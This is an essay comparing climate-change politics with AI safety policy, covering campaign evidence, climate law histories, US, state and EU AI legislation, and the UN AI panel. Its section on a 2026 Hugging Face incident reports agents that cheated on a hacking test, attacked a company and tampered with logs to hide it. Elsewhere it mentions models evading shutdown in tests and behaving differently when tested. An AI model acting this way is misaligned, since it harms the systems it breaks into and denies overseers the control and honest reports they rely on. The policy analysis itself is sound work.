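Hou and colleagues, Kestin and Soares, and Hoes and Gilardi all questioned people straight after they had read or heard the message, so their results can't show whether anyone was still worried a month later. Even the better-funded climate studies struggle with follow-up. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only 25 percent replied, too few to detect whether the effects had lasted.

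Votes are even harder to change. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that canvassing, calls and mail had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They found some effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Messages about AI might therefore matter more in those contests, particularly while neither party is closely identified with the issue, but this is a guess based on studies of other subjects.

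Climate researchers are starting to test messages outside the laboratory. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports a doorstep test of the consensus message, but with only 158 participants. Voelkel's team plans larger field tests of its best messages, according to Reinhart and Pobis.

A good test of a message about AI would need to be very large. If a vote is split evenly, a shift of 1 percentage point is an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, so by the rule of thumb above, researchers would need about 40,000 people in each group. If only a quarter answered a later survey, they would have to start with 160,000 in each. It might be cheaper to choose precincts at random, send the message to every household in half of them, and compare the official election results.

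## What moved climate policy, and what is moving AI policy?

A campaign can change votes without changing the law, and many political scientists think this happened with climate policy. They argue that the people who stood to lose from climate policy were organised and well connected whichever party governed, so better messages would have made little difference.

### Polluters in both parties

In his 2020 book *Carbon Captured*, Matto Mildenberger argues that carbon polluters enjoy "double representation". According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he teaches politics, polluters are represented on the left by industrial unions that fear job losses and on the right by business associations that want to avoid the costs. In a webinar summary published by ISEP, he adds that governments of either side therefore accommodated polluters when they designed climate policy.

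The same issue splits the people who might support a climate law. Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021) contrasts coal miners with teachers, who may vote for the same party but have very different stakes in a carbon tax. Norway, for example, introduced one of the world's first carbon taxes in 1991 but exempted much of its heavy industry, which both employers and unions defended.

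Double representation explains well why climate laws so often spare or compensate polluters. It explains the timing of policy less well, because a country's industries change slowly, while its policy sometimes changes sharply within a year or two.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. In 2016 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about 100 senior congressional aides to guess how many of their constituents supported each of five policies. The study, published in 2019, found that the average aide thought only a minority wanted limits on carbon dioxide, when a majority did. Aides who had more contact with business groups guessed less accurately. Only about a tenth of the aides the researchers approached took part. The study also can't show that lobbyists caused the errors, because an aide who already sympathises with business may accept more of its meetings.

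If the result holds more widely, climate communicators have spent a lot of effort on the wrong audience, because raising public support by 2 points achieves little when a senator's office underestimates that support by 20.

### The ozone treaty

People who believe vivid warnings work often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited the halocarbons destroying the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. NASA turned its satellite data into coloured maps of a "hole", which were easy to understand. The loss of ozone was also likely to cause skin cancer, which people already feared.

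The ozone hole probably influenced the treaty less than most people assume. Scientists had not yet proved what caused it when governments met in Montreal, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions.

The manufacturers' change of position is easier to connect to the outcome. In September 1986 the main American trade group for makers and users of these chemicals dropped its opposition to international limits. DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The companies also expected rules at home, because an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency and obtained a deadline for a decision, and a treaty would at least put their European competitors under the same limits.

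Earlier warnings had helped to create that threat. After chemists warned of the danger in 1974, many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the government banned most sprays that used the chemicals. So communication made regulation likely, which made a treaty attractive to industry. This reading rests on the order of events and on participants' memoirs, which are reasonable evidence but can't replace a comparison. The ozone hole probably mattered more afterwards, when governments tightened the 1987 limits into a complete phase-out.

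### Britain's Climate Change Act

In 2005 the British branch of Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law committing the government to cut emissions every year. Nearly 200,000 people contacted their members of Parliament, and more than 400 of the 646 members signed a motion in support. In September 2006 David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, who wanted his party to look more modern, called for a climate bill. The Stern Review came out at the end of October, and the Labour government promised a bill in November.

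The campaign and Cameron both came before the Stern review, so the review can't have started the process. It probably helped by giving ministers an economic case, commissioned by the Treasury, to use against colleagues who worried about the cost. In 2014 Neil Carter and Michael Jacobs gave much of the credit for Labour's climate policy in these years to competition between the parties. Jacobs had advised Gordon Brown, so he knew the events well but had an interest in how people remembered them.

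The Act is the strongest evidence here that communication moved policy, since the campaign asked for a particular law and got it within about three years. But Mildenberger's theory also fits. British coal mines employed well over 100,000 people in the early 1980s but only a few thousand by 2008, so Labour had few miners left to protect.

### Why cap and trade failed in America

Seven months after the British Act became law, the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to cap American emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Senate leaders gave up on the bill in July 2010 without bringing it to a vote.

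The sociologist Theda Skocpol published a study of the failure in 2013. Large environmental groups had formed an alliance with companies such as DuPont and Duke Energy and worked out a compromise that gave many permits away. They assumed that Congress would follow once enough businesses had agreed, and they used advertising to keep public opinion favourable. Supporters of Barack Obama's health reform, which did pass, had built a network of organisations across the states that could press wavering members of Congress, but the climate alliance had not.

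Its opponents did have one, in the conservative Tea Party movement. Andreas Madestam and colleagues measured the movement's influence by comparing places where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of its first large rallies, with places that were equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. The dry places had bigger rallies, gave Republicans more votes in 2010, and had representatives who voted more conservatively. Since the weather was effectively random, this is unusually good evidence that organised protest can change politics, although the rallies were mostly about taxes and spending.

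Skocpol's account of what the alliance lacked is persuasive, but a better network might still have lost. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and several Democrats represented states that depended on coal or oil. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in West Virginia in 2010 after running an advertisement in which he shot a copy of the bill with a rifle.

### A date for governments to copy

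The IPCC's 2018 report influenced governments more directly than most of its predecessors because it gave them a date for reaching net zero carbon dioxide emissions. To keep warming to 1.5°C, the world would have to get there around 2050. By the Glasgow climate summit of 2021, countries producing about 90 percent of the world's economic output had announced net zero targets, many of them for 2050.

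In Britain the change took a single debate of about 90 minutes in the House of Commons, with no vote, because the 2008 Act let ministers tighten the target by order. School strikes and the protest group Extinction Rebellion were also prominent in the news in early 2019, so nobody can say how much the report, the strikes and the protests each contributed. The report clearly influenced the wording of the targets, but its influence on emissions is much harder to find, because a government can announce a target for 2050 without closing a power station before the next election.

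### The subsidies that were meant to protect themselves

In 2022 American Democrats passed the largest climate law in the country's history without charging anyone for emissions. The Inflation Reduction Act offered about $370 billion, mostly in tax credits, for electric cars, wind and solar power, and other clean technology. Its name did not mention the climate. Manchin, by then a senator, had the deciding vote and settled the terms in private talks with his party's leader. One term made new wind and solar leases on federal land depend on new oil and gas leases, the kind of accommodation Mildenberger describes.

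Supporters hoped Republicans would defend the subsidies, because most of the new factories were going to districts that elected Republicans. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect the credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the budget law President Trump signed that July. The law ended the credits for electric cars within three months and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects. Credits for nuclear power largely survived, as did those for carbon capture, which the oil industry wanted.

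Jobs in a member's district did not outweigh loyalty to the party and its president. Three years may also have been too short for the new industries to organise as well as the old ones had.

### Protest, lawsuits and bad weather

In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Researchers call this a radical flank effect, in which one group's extreme tactics make more moderate groups look reasonable.

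The increase was small, and without a comparison group Ostarek and his colleagues couldn't rule out that something else that month had caused it. Earlier experiments with fictional protest groups, by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, found the same effect, which makes it more likely that the protests caused the increase. But a small rise in support for Friends of the Earth doesn't show that protests can change the law in their favor. Parliament responded to the protests by passing the Public Order Act of 2023, which gave the police more power to stop protests.

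Lawsuits can have a more visible effect. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Dutch government for doing too little to protect citizens from climate change. In 2015 a court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Existing policies would have cut them by 17 percent at most. The Dutch supreme court upheld the order in December 2019, and the government closed one coal plant early and restricted others. Emissions in 2020 were just over 25 percent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic and a mild winter, but rose again the next year.

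The causal evidence here is good because the government's own forecast shows roughly what would have happened without the order. But the method is hard to repeat in other countries. American courts dismissed a similar suit by 21 young people, *Juliana v. United States*, after nearly ten years of litigation.

A 2019 review of dozens of studies by Peter Howe and colleagues found that extreme weather usually changes opinion only a little. Chad Hazlett and Mildenberger found a clearer effect in California, where people living within about five kilometres of a recent wildfire were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for environmental ballot measures. Almost all of that increase came from Democratic areas. Alarming events seem to strengthen people's existing views more than they change minds, so the effect of one involving AI is hard to predict.

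### California tries twice

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was the first serious attempt to regulate frontier AI developers in the United States. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them for catastrophic dangers, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

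The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said it based strict standards on a model's size without sufficiently considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). That was a serious objection, but politics probably mattered too, since AI companies, like carbon polluters, had allies in the party most inclined to regulate them.

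Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. He based it on a report that Newsom had commissioned from experts, and he consulted the companies. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it late in the session, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill and that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions.

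The weaker law still gave critics a legal basis for complaint. Before SB 53, no law specifically required companies to keep their own safety promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own published framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous".

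### New York and Europe

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. After the industry lobbied, Governor Kathy Hochul asked to scale it back. They compromised: Hochul signed the original bill that December, and legislators agreed to make her changes the following year (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*).

The state has moved slowly since then. Its new oversight office had just made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Developers therefore gained a year and a half after the legislature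 voted just by waiting.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring and credit scoring. ChatGPT appeared while the Parliament was still working on its version, and the Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with voluntary codes, which would have helped the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. They failed, and the duties became law in 2024.

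The opponents then pushed for delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, officially because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The proposal kept August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models. Rules on hiring and credit scoring affect thousands of businesses across Europe, while the duties for the most capable models affect a handful of companies, most of them American, so it isn't surprising that the European businesses won more sympathy in Brussels.

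### The attempts to override state laws

AI companies complain that 50 sets of state rules would be unworkable, and they have asked Congress for a single national law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from that year's budget bill. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass a ban (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). That attempt failed too, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He couldn't repeal them by executive order, so he directed federal lawyers to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

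In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the next attempt, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. An AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

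The coalition that has protected state laws is therefore broad but disunited. Unions want to protect jobs, consumer groups want to protect privacy and children, and safety groups want to prevent a catastrophe. They can all oppose the same freeze, but they would find it much harder to agree on a national law instead. Supporters of a carbon price had similar trouble.

### The Hugging Face incident

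OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Two of its models carried out the attack to cheat on a test, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing in September that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents to evaluate their hacking skills (many agents can run on one model). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

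This event looked like a small example of the loss of control that people had warned about for years. It had a named victim, and a company admitted what had happened. If alarming events lead to laws, this one should have led to one.

Oil spills give a rough standard for how quickly an event can change policy. American legislators had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for spills at sea when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied such "focusing events", found that they change policy mainly when organised groups are ready to use them. Even with pictures of dying birds and a bill that already existed in several versions, Congress took 17 months to pass the oil law, and less than five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

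### What Congress did

Two days after the disclosure, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security would hold that power (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter rules for larger developers. Most of these provisions came from their June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), so the incident can't have inspired them. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national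 rules for advanced AI*). This could revive the dispute over state laws.

Bullis (2026) found in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026), Republican Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions and invited him to testify, but Altman declined.

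At the hearing Hawley proposed that developers pay for any damage their systems do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing laws on negligence and defective products might allow some claims. But criminal law usually requires proof that a person intended the harm, which is a problem when an AI agent acts by itself. Ohm suggested strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that the company would pay whether or not it had been careless.

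China was the main objection to a pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared her worry, but Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Senators made much the same argument as Ernst against the Kyoto treaty in 1997, and it also persuaded members of both parties.

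In July the White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). By mid-September President Trump was calling the wider warnings about AI a hoax. Congress has passed none of the bills.

### What California did

Newsom signed two AI safety laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that check AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, long before the incident. The incident may have made them easier to sign, but nobody has shown that they would have failed without it.

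The incident had a clearer effect on Newsom's position. On 18 September he asked state agencies to recommend new rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed. He also wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies and a duty to report any loss of control. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes this as a response to public alarm over several escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic agents. This is about as strong as evidence from a single case can be, because the same politician changed his mind about the same measure in two years.

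But other things had also changed. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several heads of AI companies had just called for a slowdown. Newsom was about to leave office, and opposing Trump on AI had become attractive to a Democrat.

The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, but the agencies advised against doing so immediately.

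| Measure | Did it exist before the incident? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Yes, since 2025 | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Yes, within the June draft | Introduced |
| Kill switch bill (Congress) | Made public two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Introduced |
| Liability for damage by AI agents (Congress) | Partly, in existing state law | Discussed at a hearing |
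| Shutdown power and outside testing (California) | Yes, in similar form in SB 1047 | Recommended |
| Power to cap self-improvement (California) | Not in SB 1047 | Recommended |

The only measures in the table that have become law are the two that legislators had nearly finished. As with the *Exxon Valdez*, the event helped people who had already drafted legislation. California also passed other technology laws that month, including 13 bills to protect children. They also included new protections for workers, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Those laws concern harms that voters can see, and large organisations represent children and workers.

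### Who pressed for a law?

The attempts to turn the Hugging Face incident into policy have come mostly from small expert groups. METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI systems, gave evidence to the Senate. At the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* for an inquiry that would lead to regulation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September under the state's computer access law. The group wants an order barring the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A win would resemble Urgenda's, because a court would be telling the defendant what to do without waiting for a new law.

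Supporters of AI regulation have less experience of organising large numbers of ordinary voters. In *Newsom*, the campaign AI Special Session asks Californians to make three phone calls, which it says take about five minutes, and to demand that legislators meet at once to pass the November recommendations. It also wants an immediate cap on automated AI research, which goes further than the agencies did. The request is as specific as the Big Ask's, but the Big Ask had a national membership organisation behind it and more than three years to work, while Governor Newsom leaves office in January.

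Newsom said in late November that he was "ready to go" on a special session but needed the legislature's leaders to agree first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that Newsom has since announced he will sign an executive order, which doesn't need the leaders' agreement. The order is meant to let state agencies put new AI rules into effect faster once the legislature passes them.

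## Where does the comparison break down?

People who compare AI with climate change usually list what the two have in common. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* notes that both debates centre on a point of no return and have "doomers", and that political will may now be the main obstacle in both. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a campaigner describes expecting AI safety to be a new field but finding the way people argued about it familiar. A climate specialist who read another such essay complained that many of the parallels were true but few helped anyone decide what to do. That complaint about the similarities is fair, but the differences are more useful because they show which climate lessons may not apply.

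### Evidence from physics and evidence from tests

Carbon dioxide absorbs the same amount of heat whether or not anyone is measuring it. AI models are harder to measure, partly because some may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes further problems. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests. On many other tests the best models score almost perfectly, so the results no longer show which model is more capable. Developers also design most of the safety tests and largely decide which results governments see.

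Researchers disagree even about effects that may already have happened. The UN panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing almost no effect. The panel takes the gap between these findings as evidence that institutions matter, though differences between the studies could also explain it. Dahlgren considers this poor understanding of AI's effects the most striking contrast with climate change.

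AI researchers have one advantage over climate scientists, who can't rerun the twentieth century without coal. An AI researcher can give a model the same task a thousand times and change one instruction, so tests can provide strong evidence about today's models. But warnings of human extinction are mostly about later models. They depend on arguments about how those models will behave, and experts disagree widely about those arguments.

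This weakens the climate lesson that communicators should publicise expert agreement, but strengthens the one the IPCC learned from sea-level rise, which was to separate what scientists can estimate from what they can't rule out. A careful warning about AI would likewise separate what a model did in a test from what someone infers about its successors.

### Would an IPCC for AI help?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel summarises existing research in annual reports and can publish shorter briefs in between. Like the IPCC, it informs policy but does not prescribe it. Its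 mandate excludes military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked quickly. It first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. On 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the panel published a brief about the incident. In its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel explains that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory. The AI agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed them to.

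The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety either. The press release was less restrained, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". If governments had approved the text line by line, they would probably have removed that sentence, and the process would have taken much longer than two months.

The panel's speed has drawbacks. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that its briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments could also disown its reports more easily than the IPCC's, because none has approved the text. This matters most in the United States, which voted against the panel and has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

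The UN AI panel's independence from industry is also in doubt. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The resolution that created the panel did not specify how the panel should set its own rules. The IPCC did not adopt a conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, 23 years after its founding, but critics of the AI panel are already asking about its members and donors.

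In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who build it, although in its own report the panel attributes most harm to decisions about design and deployment. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two assessments would be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

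A panel like this can quickly tell governments what happened in an incident and which findings most experts accept. It can't settle how likely a catastrophe is or supply evidence that companies don't share.

### Seven years to write a report

The IPCC's sixth assessment ran from October 2015 to March 2023. The seventh began in July 2023 and should end with a synthesis report by late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Progress with timeline of AR7*. Governments have argued for almost three and a half years over when the three working-group reports should appear, and still have not agreed. In every earlier cycle they settled this within two years, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

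Many governments want all three reports before a review of progress under the Paris Agreement ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those asking for more time, arguing that poorer countries need it to publish research and review drafts. Kari De Pryck, a lecturer at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction but that some of the concerns were legitimate. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that four timetables remained by October. The proposed dates for any one report differ by at most ten months.

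AI changes a lot in ten months. The UN panel cites a count of 107 notable AI models produced in 2025, about two a week. It reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. It also cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the length would double 12 times in seven years, making the tasks about 4,000 times longer. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would be obsolete before it appeared.

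Annual reports would also have difficulty keeping up, because at these rates the tasks would become three to eight times longer between one report and the next. The panel's preliminary report described laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Less than three weeks after the report's release, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked a real company.

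AI campaigners can't count on having the decades that climate campaigners had, which weakens the case for patience. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay written soon after the 2023 call for a six-month pause, advised campaigners to "play a long game", build organisations and gradually shift public opinion. It predicted that the next few years of disruption would resemble problems that society already knew how to handle. Campaigners do need organisations, which take years to build, but because they may have less time, it is more important to have legislation drafted before an alarming event.

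Because AI develops quickly, a forecast about it can also fail within a year or two, whereas scientists needed about 30 years to properly judge James Hansen's 1988 climate projection. Predicting a date for an AI catastrophe is therefore even riskier than predicting one for a climate catastrophe was for campaigners.

### A few developers and two rival states

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable models in 2025. AI companies also depend on a few suppliers. According to the UN panel, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each have at least 80 percent of the world market for one step in the supply chain. Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and ASML makes the machines that print them.

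AI campaigners have less reason than climate campaigners to use messages like those about personal carbon footprints, which did little to change behaviour even for the climate. A household can cut its emissions by driving less, but it can't make an AI model safer by using it less. Negotiators also have fewer parties to bring together on AI than on climate, as they did with the producers of ozone-destroying chemicals.

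Rivalry may make it less useful for one AI developer to stop than for one country to cut its emissions. If a country that produces a tenth of the world's emissions halves them, global emissions fall by 5 percent. Some of that may be lost if factories move abroad, but the cut usually still helps. Stopping one AI developer may not help, because the effect depends on how its rival responds. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 19 percent. If one stops and the other carries on as before, the risk falls to 10 percent. If the other takes over its staff and customers, hurries, and doubles its own risk, the total rises to 20 percent. If the remaining developer slows down because it no longer has a rival, the risk falls below 10 percent.

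People who say that a pause would only help China are assuming something like the bad case. They may also fear Chinese military power more than an accident, which is a separate argument. The UN vote is slight evidence that China will take part in international work on AI, but a government gives up very little by supporting a panel that can't restrict anyone. Leading by example is therefore a weaker strategy for AI than for the climate, and an agreement that binds both countries is worth more.

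Controls on nuclear weapons may be a better model for such an agreement than the Paris pledges. *To Address AI Risks* suggests this because clean energy can beat coal on price, whereas safe AI is unlikely to be more profitable than unsafe AI, so developers will always have a reason to cheat. Inspectors could also look for large data centres and track the chips in them. But AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it has almost no way to prevent misuse, even if few companies could have built the model.

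### What if the warning is wrong?

A government that cuts emissions too quickly raises energy prices and may put people out of work. But it also gets cleaner air, which saves lives even if the planet warms less than expected. A government that wrongly restricts AI might delay new medicines and get much less in return.

The size of that loss depends on which AI systems are restricted. The UN panel credits AI with predicting the structures of more than 200 million proteins and with helping to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Both results came from systems built for one task, so limits on training the largest general-purpose models would hardly have affected them. Such limits could reduce other gains, such as the more than tenfold speedup in materials discovery that the panel attributes to AI agents running chemistry laboratories.

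The economic gains from AI affect how high the risk of extinction must be to justify a pause. As a rough calculation, suppose AI would add 1 percentage point to economic growth each year, and governments pause it for two years. Output would then be about 2 percent lower in every later year. A pause certain to prevent human extinction would be worthwhile if the risk of extinction were 2 percent, which is below the AI specialists' median estimate of 3 percent. If the pause removed only a fifth of the risk, the risk would have to be 10 percent to justify it. Supporters of a pause therefore need to explain what researchers would do with the time and why that work would make AI safer. Testing and inspection would cost much less than either a pause or rebuilding the world's energy system.

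The two mistakes also differ in how easily a government can correct them. It can lift a pause, even if the lost years are gone, but nobody can recall a published model. Carbon dioxide is also hard to take back, because much of it stays in the air for centuries.

Climate campaigners learned to suspect anyone who dwelt on the cost of action, often with good reason. That suspicion is less reliable in debates about AI. Solar panels can produce the same electricity as a coal plant, but the benefits that a restriction on AI would delay can be large and may have no substitute.

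### Other warnings, other lessons

The essay's author responded to the climate specialist's complaint about the comparison by suggesting three lessons. Two came from the ozone treaty: to set measurable thresholds that trigger rules, and to make it costly for countries to stay out. The third was to work through organisations that already have political access.

Anyone who studies only climate change will tend to blame the disappointing results on whatever climate campaigners did, even if campaigners on other issues did the same and succeeded.

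In the 1990s, engineers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail in 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Many people then concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. They had some evidence, since countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few serious failures. But those countries benefited from software that others had already repaired.

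Nuclear power shows that a warning can also be too effective. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators approved no new reactors until 2012, although rising costs and slower growth in demand had already led power companies to cancel many orders. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues found that earlier in the phase-out, fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power, and deaths from air pollution made up most of the resulting cost.

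| Danger | Who had to act | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | A few chemical companies and their governments | Substitutes within about five years | Companies phased out the chemicals |
| Year-2000 problem | Owners of computer systems | Known repairs | Owners fixed most important systems in time |
| Nuclear accidents | Power companies and regulators | Stricter rules, or other fuels | Fewer reactors, and more air pollution in some places |
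| Climate change | Nearly everyone who burns fuel | Clean energy, expensive until recently | Slow and incomplete action |

People warned of disaster in all four cases, so frightening language alone can't explain why the results differed. How many people had to act and whether a remedy was available seem to explain more, though four hand-picked cases can't prove it.

Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few producers, but experts disagree about whether its dangers have a remedy. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thinks that developers could avoid much of the danger by doing about 40 things, none of which seems very hard. The UN panel reports a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. If Shlegeris is right, campaigners can ask companies to adopt specific measures now, much as engineers asked for software repairs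 in the 1990s, but if the panel is right, they also have to persuade governments to fund research and limit what companies build until that research succeeds.
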